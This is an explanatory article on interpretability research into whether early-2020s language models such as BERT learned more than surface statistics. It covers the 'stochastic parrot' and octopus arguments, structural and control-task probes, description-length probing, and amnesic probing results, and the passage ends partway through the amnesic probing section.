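# Interpretability evidence on whether early-2020s language models learned more than surface statistics of text

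## The claim that language models learn only surface statistics, and how it can be tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, usually text. Around 2020 such models, especially Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT series, were scoring well on tests meant to measure language understanding, and researchers began to dispute what the scores showed. Several linguists and computer scientists argued that the models had learned which words go together, usually called surface statistics, and nothing about what the words describe. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, responded with experiments. They searched the models for representations of grammar, colours, game boards, places and dates, and in some cases altered the ones they found to see whether the models' predictions changed.

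### What the training consists of

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position and mixes in information from other positions, so "bank" can have one vector in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about a loan. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

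Training repeats one small correction an enormous number of times. The network assigns probabilities to possible tokens without access to the right one, and the training program then adjusts the network's parameters so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. Parameters are the numbers that stay fixed across inputs once training ends. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists 340 million parameters for BERT and 175 billion for GPT-3, which were trained on 16 and 570 gigabytes of text respectively. The training procedure does not label words as nouns or connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

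BERT-type models are trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, while GPT-type models are trained to predict the next token from the preceding ones only. An activation at a given token can therefore hold information about later words in BERT but not in GPT. A GPT-type model can also write text, because a program can append the predicted token and run the network again, which is how chatbots produce their answers.

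### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote it as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, in which each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, joins expressions to their conventional meanings, the part that stays constant across speakers and occasions. They argued that a system trained on text alone lacks the signal to learn either relation, because a text corpus contains expressions but not the intents or conventional meanings paired with them, and that more text does not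 help.

Bender and Koller's illustration has become better known than their definitions. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never been on land, but he is good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually predicts accurately how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it works for B. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" appears in the same sort of message as "mango", so he replies with a compliment that B used to send on such occasions. A accepts the reply, but only because she reads meaning into it. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful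 answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early model in the GPT series, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

A companion example replaces English with the programming language Java. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller conceded that this test is unfair, but they used it to argue that the task is impossible because the text of a program contains no information about how to run it.

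They accepted evidence that BERT had learned subject-verb agreement and something like sentence structure, and they wrote that it had probably learned "something about meaning", in the way that syntax reflects meaning without being it. Experiments also supported their argument. Niven and Kao found that BERT's impressive score on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance once they balanced the words that hinted at the answer across right and wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues built sentence pairs on which a shortcut based on overlapping words gives the wrong answer, and BERT did significantly worse than guessing.

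The testable part of the argument is the claim that the octopus must fail. Bender and Koller reasoned that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. That follows only if nothing lies between memorising replies and grasping meaning. An octopus that had worked out from the messages alone what snaps, what floats and what ties to what could answer many new questions without having seen a coconut. Whether next-token training pushes a network towards learning anything like this is an empirical question. Evidence about what networks learn cannot test the definitional half of the argument, because Bender and Koller ruled that the vectors inside neural networks are neither conventional meanings, since they lack an interpretation, nor communicative intents.

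The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues is mostly about other topics, such as the energy use of large models and the biases in text from the web. Its section on coherence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities of combination, "without any reference to meaning", and calls such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The section also claims that no communicative intent and no "model of the world" lies behind the text, which goes further than anything in the octopus story. Its argument is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. This is a decent reason to deny communicative intent, but a much weaker reason to deny that the network holds a model of the world, which researchers can test by examining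 the inside of the network.

Some researchers did not accept this conclusion at the time. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) wrote that scepticism about future models might be premature. They found it far from obvious that such models could achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. In a February 2026 interview with El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender still held that language models only manipulate form.

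### A theorem about assertions

Bender and Koller saw a gap in the Java example. Real code contains unit tests, short checks such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, which programmers expect to pass, so the text of the code gives some information about what the code does. Bender and Koller argued that a learner must already be able to recognise and interpret a unit test to benefit from it. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could gain from such information in the best possible case.

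Their set-up favors the learner, a machine called μ, by giving it access to an oracle. The oracle is an imaginary device that takes any two expressions and a context (the text before and after) and reports whether the two have the same value in that context. The learner can query the oracle as it turns each expression into a representation. A second machine, δ, has no access to the oracle. It receives two of these representations and a context, and must determine whether the two expressions are equal in that context. The learner has emulated the language only if δ is right for every pair of expressions in every context where both are valid.

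This works for strongly transparent languages, in which each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. For these languages, μ can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, query the oracle on whether each one equals the given expression, and stop at the first that does. The search always stops, since every expression equals itself. μ then represents the expression by that string's position in the order, so two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

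This no longer holds when a language has variables. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small Python-like languages in which a function `leq()` returns whether n < M. The number n is written out in each program, while M has a fixed value m that differs between languages, may be infinite, and is unknown to the learner. Suppose m is infinite and the learner queries the oracle on whether `leq()` equals `True` for various values of n. The oracle returns yes every time. The learner must stop after finitely many queries, so let N be the largest n it tried. In the language where m = N + 1, the same queries would return the same answers, so μ produces the same representations for both languages. But for any n above N, `leq()` is true in the first language and false in the second. Since δ receives identical inputs in both cases, it must be wrong in one of them.

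Merrill and colleagues read this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case. They suspected that a similar result holds for English, where "the dog" and "that" also refer to different things in different contexts, but they said explicitly that they had proved nothing about natural languages. The impossibility result concerns a whole family of languages at once, and anyone who knows m can emulate the corresponding language. The result also requires perfection over unboundedly large numbers. Merrill and colleagues noted that if n is capped, a binary search finds m in a number of questions proportional to log n. A human programmer given only assertions would face the same limit as the machine. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of flawless equivalence judgements from assertions alone. It leaves open whether a model trained on a finite amount of ordinary text develops a partly accurate,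 mostly serviceable representation of what the text is about, which is what interpretability researchers looked for.

### Four things "surface statistics" has meant

In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal reports a complaint by the researcher David Manheim that people repeat "stochastic parrot" without specifying what the argument is. The term "surface statistics" is similarly unclear, because writers have used it to mean at least four different things. A made-up sentence helps to tell them apart: "The letters that arrived yesterday from my aunt in Leeds ___ late." A good model should prefer "were" to "was".

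The crudest version of the claim is that a model only reproduces sequences it has memorised. A new sentence from the model would refute this, but it is hard to confirm that a sentence is new when the model was trained on a large part of the web.

N-gram counts are a more capable alternative. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer according to Bender and colleagues. They mention an English model with 1.8 trillion n-grams. N-gram models can handle many sentences nobody has written before. In the example, though, the five words before the gap are "from my aunt in Leeds". None of them is plural, so a model that reliably writes "were" in such places is not just counting short runs of words.

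Word co-occurrence captures still more. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn a static word embedding, one fixed vector per word, from the words that appear near it across a corpus. "Coconut" and "mango" get similar vectors, which is roughly the similarity the octopus had noticed. These vectors encode a surprising amount, including that "letters" is plural. But they cannot encode anything about a particular sentence, because the vector for "letters" is the same whether the word is the subject of the main verb or part of a subordinate clause.

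Kenneth Li gave "surface statistics" its broadest sense in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), where he described them as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process generating the sequence. This definition covers more than memorised text, n-grams and co-occurrence. For example, a model might follow the rule "match the verb to the first noun in the sentence". This rule gives the right answer for the aunt's letters and many other English sentences, but it is not the rule of English. It fails on "Behind the letters a photograph was hiding", where the first noun is "letters" but the verb agrees with "photograph".

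An experiment can refute the claim in one of these senses without refuting it in the others. A model that handles new sentences has done more than memorise, but it may still be counting n-grams. If a model's activations carry more information than static embeddings do, it has learned more than co-occurrence in that sense, but it may still be applying the first-noun rule. The claim is hardest to refute in Li's sense, because a critic can always propose another correlation, and an experimenter can only rule out those that somebody has thought of.

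### Probes, baselines and interventions

Good behaviour alone rarely shows which account is right, so researchers also study activations. To test whether a GPT-type model tracks the grammatical number of the subject in the example of the aunt's letters, a researcher could write several thousand sentences of the same pattern, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one. She runs the model on each sentence up to the gap and saves the activation x at the last word, "Leeds". Then she trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in x and b is a constant. If the sum is positive, the probe predicts "plural". She fits w and b on some of the sentences and tests them on the rest, which use different subject nouns.

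Suppose a probe reads the model's vector at "Leeds" and correctly identifies an earlier noun, such as "letters", as singular or plural 95 times in 100. Interpreting that score requires a baseline, which is the same test on something simpler. One baseline is the static embedding of "Leeds", which is the same in every sentence, so a probe on it scores 50. If the probe had read the vector at "letters" instead, the static embedding would have done as well as the model, and the experiment would have shown only that "letters" is a plural word. Another common baseline is a network with random, untrained parameters. Even random layers pass on traces of earlier words, from which a probe can score above chance, and only the margin above that score is due to training. A powerful probe might also compute the answer from such traces, so many researchers prefer linear probes or add control tasks that check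 whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels just as easily.

None of this shows that the number of the subject plays any part in the prediction. For that she needs an intervention, a change to the activation while the model is running. Replacing x with

x − 2(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖²

flips the sign of the probe's sum and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. She then lets the remaining layers finish. If the model relies on this information, the probability of "were" should drop and that of "was" should rise, while a push of the same size in a random direction should do little. If nothing happens, the probe has found something that the later layers do not use, or the network has a second copy at another position that the edit missed.

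Every experiment with these tools raises three questions. Can a probe read the information out of the model better than out of a sensible baseline? Does the model use the information, so that editing it changes the output in the predicted way? Does the result hold up on unfamiliar inputs? The last question matters because, as The Gradient article explains, a model that relies on spurious correlations may go wrong on data unlike its training data. For the verb example, unfamiliar inputs would be invented nouns, much longer clauses between subject and verb, or sentences like the one about the photograph. Li and his colleagues ran a more drastic test on Othello-GPT, a model trained only on moves in a board game. They edited its activations to represent positions that no sequence of moves can reach.

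A model could pass on all three counts without any of its words referring to anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the worry that an ungrounded system's representations can only gain meaning from the perspective of an outside interpreter. Every probing study has such an interpreter, the researcher who decides that a positive sum stands for "plural". Suppose someone opened up the octopus and found an accurate map of both islands, which he consulted whenever he answered and could still use after A moved to a new beach. The map would be strong evidence against the claim that he has no model of the world, but Bender and Koller could still reply that he would not recognize a coconut if he saw one.

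## Grammar trees in BERT's vectors

Bender and Koller granted that BERT had learned something like sentence structure, though not meaning. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) had looked for entire grammar trees in the activations of BERT and of ELMo, a slightly older language model, and found them to a surprising extent. Other researchers then argued over how much of a probe's success is due to the model rather than the probe.

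### Trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to its head, the one word it depends on. Only the root, usually the main verb, has no head. In "The letters from Leeds arrived", the root is "arrived", and its subject, "letters", depends on it. "The" and "from" depend on "letters", and "Leeds" depends on "from". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Letters" is one link from "arrived", while "Leeds" is three links away, even though it is right next to "arrived" in the sentence.

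Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains why a network that only predicts words might benefit from such a tree. "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away. A model that had these distances could better predict that the chef will go shopping and return to the restaurant.

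The distances between all pairs of words determine the links of the tree, since words at distance one are neighbours. Hewitt and Manning therefore searched for distances. BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, has 1,024 numbers in each activation, and these must carry much besides grammar. So they first multiplied each activation by a matrix B, which can single out the part that matters. Their hypothesis was that one B, the same for every sentence, satisfies

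‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

where h_i is the activation at word i and d(i, j) is the number of tree steps between words i and j. To compute the left side, one subtracts one activation from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares each of the resulting numbers and adds them up.

The sentence about the letters has ten pairs of words. Four numbers per word are enough to get all ten distances exactly right:

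| Word | Hangs from | Steps to the root | Possible value of Bh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | letters | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| letters | arrived | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| from | letters | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Leeds | from | 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| arrived | (root) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The difference between "Leeds" and "arrived" is (0, 1, 1, −1), and its squares add up to 3, the correct number of steps. The difference between "The" and "from" is (1, −1, 0, 0), which gives 2. This works because each link has its own coordinate, and the same method works for any tree. Unsquared distances could not match this tree. "The", "from" and "arrived" are each one step from "letters" and two steps from one another, so any two of them would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of "letters", which is impossible for three points. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left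 the reason to future work.

Hewitt and Manning trained B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with hand-annotated trees. If the current B puts "Leeds" and "arrived" at a squared distance of 1.2 when their distance in the tree is 3, that pair contributes an error of 1.8. Training adjusts B to reduce the sum of the errors for all pairs, divided by the square of the sentence length, while BERT's own parameters stay fixed. On new sentences, a program builds a tree from the predicted distances by linking the closest words first and skipping any link that would close a loop. The score is the percentage of links that match the annotated tree, regardless of their direction. To recover the directions, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's vector, after multiplication by that matrix, matches the word's number of steps to the root.

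They ran the same procedure on four baselines. One links each word to the next, which gets three of the four links right in the example but misses the one between "letters" and "arrived". Another uses ELMo's vectors before the model adds any context. A third replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of these vectors over the sentence, where the weights halve with each word of distance from that word. The last passes the context-free vectors through a recurrent layer with random, untrained parameters.

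| What the tree is built from | Links correct (%) | Root correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

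The fair baseline is the untrained layer, which still gets about 60% of the links right. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees mostly departed in simple ways from a chain linking each word to the next. Training on text accounts for the other 23 points or so of BERT-large's score. Vectors that ignore context do far worse, so the co-occurrence patterns captured by static word embeddings can't explain the result. The trees also take up little room in BERT's vectors, since allowing the transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 numbers did not improve the score.

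"Correct" here means agreement with one particular way of drawing trees. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a comparison in which, for most languages, BERT and ELMo scored better on one widely used annotation scheme than on a variant of it. It also describes a more impressive result, in which a single linear probe recovered tree distances from a multilingual version of BERT in every language tested.

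In a test described in the blog post, Hewitt put more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, even when he incorrectly made the verb plural, though the recovered trees had other mistakes, such as "the" attached to a verb. The test used only a handful of sentences, and the added nouns all came after the subject, so the "first noun" rule from the previous section would also have identified the subject correctly.

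### Grammar by layer

Hewitt and Manning's scores varied a good deal from layer to layer. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether different kinds of linguistic information appear at different depths. Older language software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out semantic roles (who did what to whom), and then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT's activations for eight tasks of this sort. Each probe labelled a marked stretch of text, or the relation between two, using only the activations inside those stretches, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

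They measured depth in two ways. In the first, a probe gets a weighted average of all layers and learns the weights along with the task. The weights are positive and add up to one, so they have a centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, where s_ℓ is the weight on layer ℓ. With weights of 0.2 on layer 10, 0.5 on layer 12 and 0.3 on layer 14, the centre is 12.2. A high value suggests that the useful information sits in the later layers.

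The second measure relies on a series of probes. The first probe uses only the context-free vectors at layer 0, the next uses layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top layer. Tenney and colleagues recorded how much each added layer raised the score, then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its gain. If layers 1, 2 and 3 added 6, 2 and 2 points and the other layers added nothing, the average would be (1×6 + 2×2 + 3×2)/10 = 1.6.

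Both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large: parts of speech first, then phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was broadly the same in the 12-layer BERT-base. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information tended to spread across the whole network.

The two measures gave different results for where in the network this happens. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to "heuristic shortcuts", since many cases can be guessed from shallow statistics and only the hard ones need more layers. Part-of-speech tagging is an extreme case, with 89% of the tags already right at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. The average layer for a task therefore depends partly on how many easy cases the test set contains.

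The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers label "toronto" as a place. In later layers, after the semantic-role probe has identified "toronto" as the thing smoked, the label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues picked such examples from ambiguous sentences and called their work exploratory.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

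A probe is itself a trained model, so a sceptic could say that it learned the grammar from human annotations rather than finding it in BERT's vectors. The matrix B can have about a million entries, which are fitted to nearly 40,000 annotated sentences from the Penn Treebank. Hewitt and Manning partially answered this objection by training the same probe on the same trees with only context-free vectors, or averages of them, as input. It hardly beat a baseline that links each word to the next, so the probe cannot learn to parse from just any informative input. Many other studies, though, used more powerful probes and simpler tasks.

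*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example of this problem in part-of-speech tagging, where a probe learns to map the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb". Such a probe has memorised a tag for the word without detecting the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this. They randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and every occurrence of the word carried that tag. "Walk", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each distinct word a rule to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. A probe's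 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested linear probes and multilayer probes on the first layer of ELMo. A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, here one layer of 1,000 units. For dependency links, which involve two words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which computes weighted sums of products of numbers from the two words' vectors.

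| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | multilayer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | multilayer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the multilayer probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one but lost most of the selectivity. On dependency links, it was better at the meaningless task than at the real one. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did help, raising selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

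Low selectivity shows that a probe could memorise, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang did find one sign that multilayer and linear probes behaved differently. The multilayer probes often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probes rarely did. They suspected that the multilayer probe was combining two cues, the final "-s" and the capitalised name, that ELMo itself had not combined.

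Selectivity also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from a random recurrent layer, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the random one. Hewitt and Liang attribute the gap to word identity being harder to recover from ELMo's second layer, which means the probe has to rely on other information to reach the same accuracy.

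*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe itself. The paper tested a prompt-based probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite. The assumption is doubtful because the vectors contain each word's identity, which is enough for a probe to learn the random label assigned to it.

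Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut is an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so the control gives all activations from the same position the same random label.

### Counting bits instead of errors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) argued that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure, because two probes can be equally accurate even if one found a simple rule and the other memorised thousands of cases. Voita and Titov proposed measuring the length of the shortest description of the labels that would suffice for someone who already has the activations.

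Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels. With 45 possible tags and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. If both have the same probe, and it gives the right label a probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get it to him.

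Voita and Titov calculated the number of bits needed to send the labels in two ways. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on them, starting from the same random numbers, and use it to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn the rule from a few examples, most of the labels take very few bits to send. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's parameters directly, with no more precision than they need, and the procedure prunes units that would take more bits to send than they save in compressing the labels.

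They reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits with the online code and the random ones took 515, compared with about 5,100 without compression. After pruning, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The most telling case is the context-free layer, where accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs for that layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by description length gave the correct order in all ten.

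Random networks performed closer to trained ones than one might hope. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's context-free vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. The online code compressed dependency labels 6.4 times using the context-free vectors, 10.5 times using the first random layer and 15.1 times using the first trained layer, so training roughly doubled the gain from adding context. For coreference, the online code was shorter with the second layer of the trained network than with that of the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one.

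### A representation cannot know more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further and asked what probing could possibly measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R carries about a label T, they argued, the natural quantity is mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards.

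BERT's parameters are fixed, so it computes its activations from the sentence alone. The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem that no computation on data can increase the information the data contains about something else. The activations therefore can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context, which is very plausible for vectors of hundreds of numbers. If so, someone could in principle recover the exact sentence from the activations, so the activations and the plain text carry exactly the same amount of information about syntax.

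If the goal is to measure mutual information, the dispute over whether probes should be simple or powerful rests on a mistake. Any probe gives only a lower bound on the information present, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so one should use the best available. Pimentel and colleagues called the question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task a false dichotomy, because the two are the same under their definition.

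They did think one could measure how much a word's context adds to the information in the word alone. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" but could be a verb elsewhere, and the context shows which it is. They compared probes on BERT with probes on context-free word vectors in eleven languages, from Basque to Urdu. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five languages. It yielded more about dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They concluded that part-of-speech tagging is a poor task for probing, because most words are not very ambiguous.

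The theorem is correct. Nobody can show that training added syntactic information, in the strict sense, to BERT's activations, because the input already had it. The same argument applies to an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations, and to a sentence in a cipher that nobody has broken. But the argument ignores that two representations can carry the same information while one is far easier to use, as the cipher shows. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Description length is one candidate, since it counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

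Hewitt and Manning's result holds up as evidence that training makes a sentence's grammar easier to extract. A reader needs to know English grammar to work out the tree from the plain text of "The letters from Leeds arrived". In BERT's middle layers, one matrix, the same for every sentence, recovers most of the tree, while the same kind of matrix does much worse on an untrained layer. BERT's later layers could also use this information, because they too begin by taking weighted sums of the activations and so can extract whatever a linear probe can. Other researchers tested whether they do use it by removing grammatical information from BERT.

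### Grammaticality in newer models

Researchers still question what syntactic probes detect. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) began with the question of whether these probes identify abstract syntax or depend on heuristic and statistical factors. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues looked instead for a single judgement, whether a sentence is grammatical, and asked whether a model represents it separately from the sentence's probability.

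Whether a sentence is grammatical often doesn't match how probable it is. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, but people often make this mistake. A correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole is probably rarer. Language models are trained to predict what people write, mistakes included, so one might expect them to track only probability.

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five, or shuffling five consecutive tokens. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" They then trained a linear probe on the last token's activation to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They used six open models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

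The test sentences instead came from three English collections, BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, which contain the subtler violations that interest linguists. On these the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's own probabilities did, even after Wang and colleagues corrected the probabilities for sentence length. This partly answers the old objection that a probe may merely have learned its own training task, because learning to detect missing and scrambled words would not obviously help it detect a verb in the wrong number. When both sentences of a pair were grammatical but one was less plausible, the probabilities did better than the probe.

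The probe's scores and the probabilities were weakly to moderately correlated, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the test. Giving the probe the sentence's probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance. The activations already partly encode the probability, and a linear regression on them accounted for between half and three quarters of its variation. The signal for grammaticality is spread widely. Probes worked well on about ten well-chosen activations out of all the layers, but random selections also carried some of the signal.

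These results show that the activations contain more information about grammaticality than the model's output probabilities do. They are weaker evidence of how much of that information comes from training, because the main comparison was not with an untrained network. The training labels are also imperfect. When Wang and colleagues had another language model check a sample of 5,000 pairs, it classified only about 94% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical.

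The English-trained probe was also tested on six other languages, using the Llama and Gemma models. AUC measures how often a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, and guessing would give 0.5. With the largest Gemma model, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.67 in Chinese, compared with 0.66 and 0.58 for the model's probabilities. With the smallest Llama model, the probe's advantage was only a few hundredths in most languages, and it had no advantage in Japanese. On matched pairs of Dutch sentences, the probabilities did better than the probe in all four models.

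## Whether BERT uses the grammar that probes find

A probe can recover most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's activations even if BERT's predictions never depend on that tree. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov 2021), a review of the method, attributes this problem to the probe being trained separately from the model. The probe's score depends on the model's activations but not on how the model uses them to predict words. A high score means that the model encodes a property, but the model uses that property only if its predictions would change without it.

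According to Belinkov, early probing studies largely assumed that networks use the information they encode. Training rewards only better predictions, so one might naturally expect a network to drop any information that doesn't help.

### Information a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that expectation on networks trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained a probe on each network to tell past from present, using different verbs for training and testing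 so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words.

With one of the designs, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Most of this information came from the static word embeddings the networks started with, which already separate "walked" from "walks". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it still did equally well on both networks. Their filter's tense labels matched the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped through.

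An artificial task avoids this problem. The inputs are strings of the letters a and b, and the right answer depends only on whether two strings begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less information about the c.

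None of these networks was BERT, and none was trained to predict words. Tracking tense and number is more useful for a language model, because both affect which words come next. The result therefore doesn't suggest that BERT doesn't use the grammar that probes find, but it does show that a probe's accuracy can't prove that BERT uses it.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from BERT's activations and counting how many words BERT then got wrong. For a property with two values, they train a linear probe with weights w and replace each activation x with

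x − (w·x)w / ‖w‖².

This removes the part of x that lies along w, so the probe's weighted sum becomes the same for every word. A new probe may still find traces of the property in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained another probe on the edited activations, removed its direction too, and continued until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with 12 labels, the probe has 12 sets of weights, so each round removes 12 directions. BERT's output layer then predicted words from what was left. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

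They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base, where each activation has 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT got 94% right when it could see the word it had to produce, and about 57% when the word was hidden, as in training. The table gives the results for hidden words.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
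|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (41) | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine parts of speech (45) | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech (12) | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
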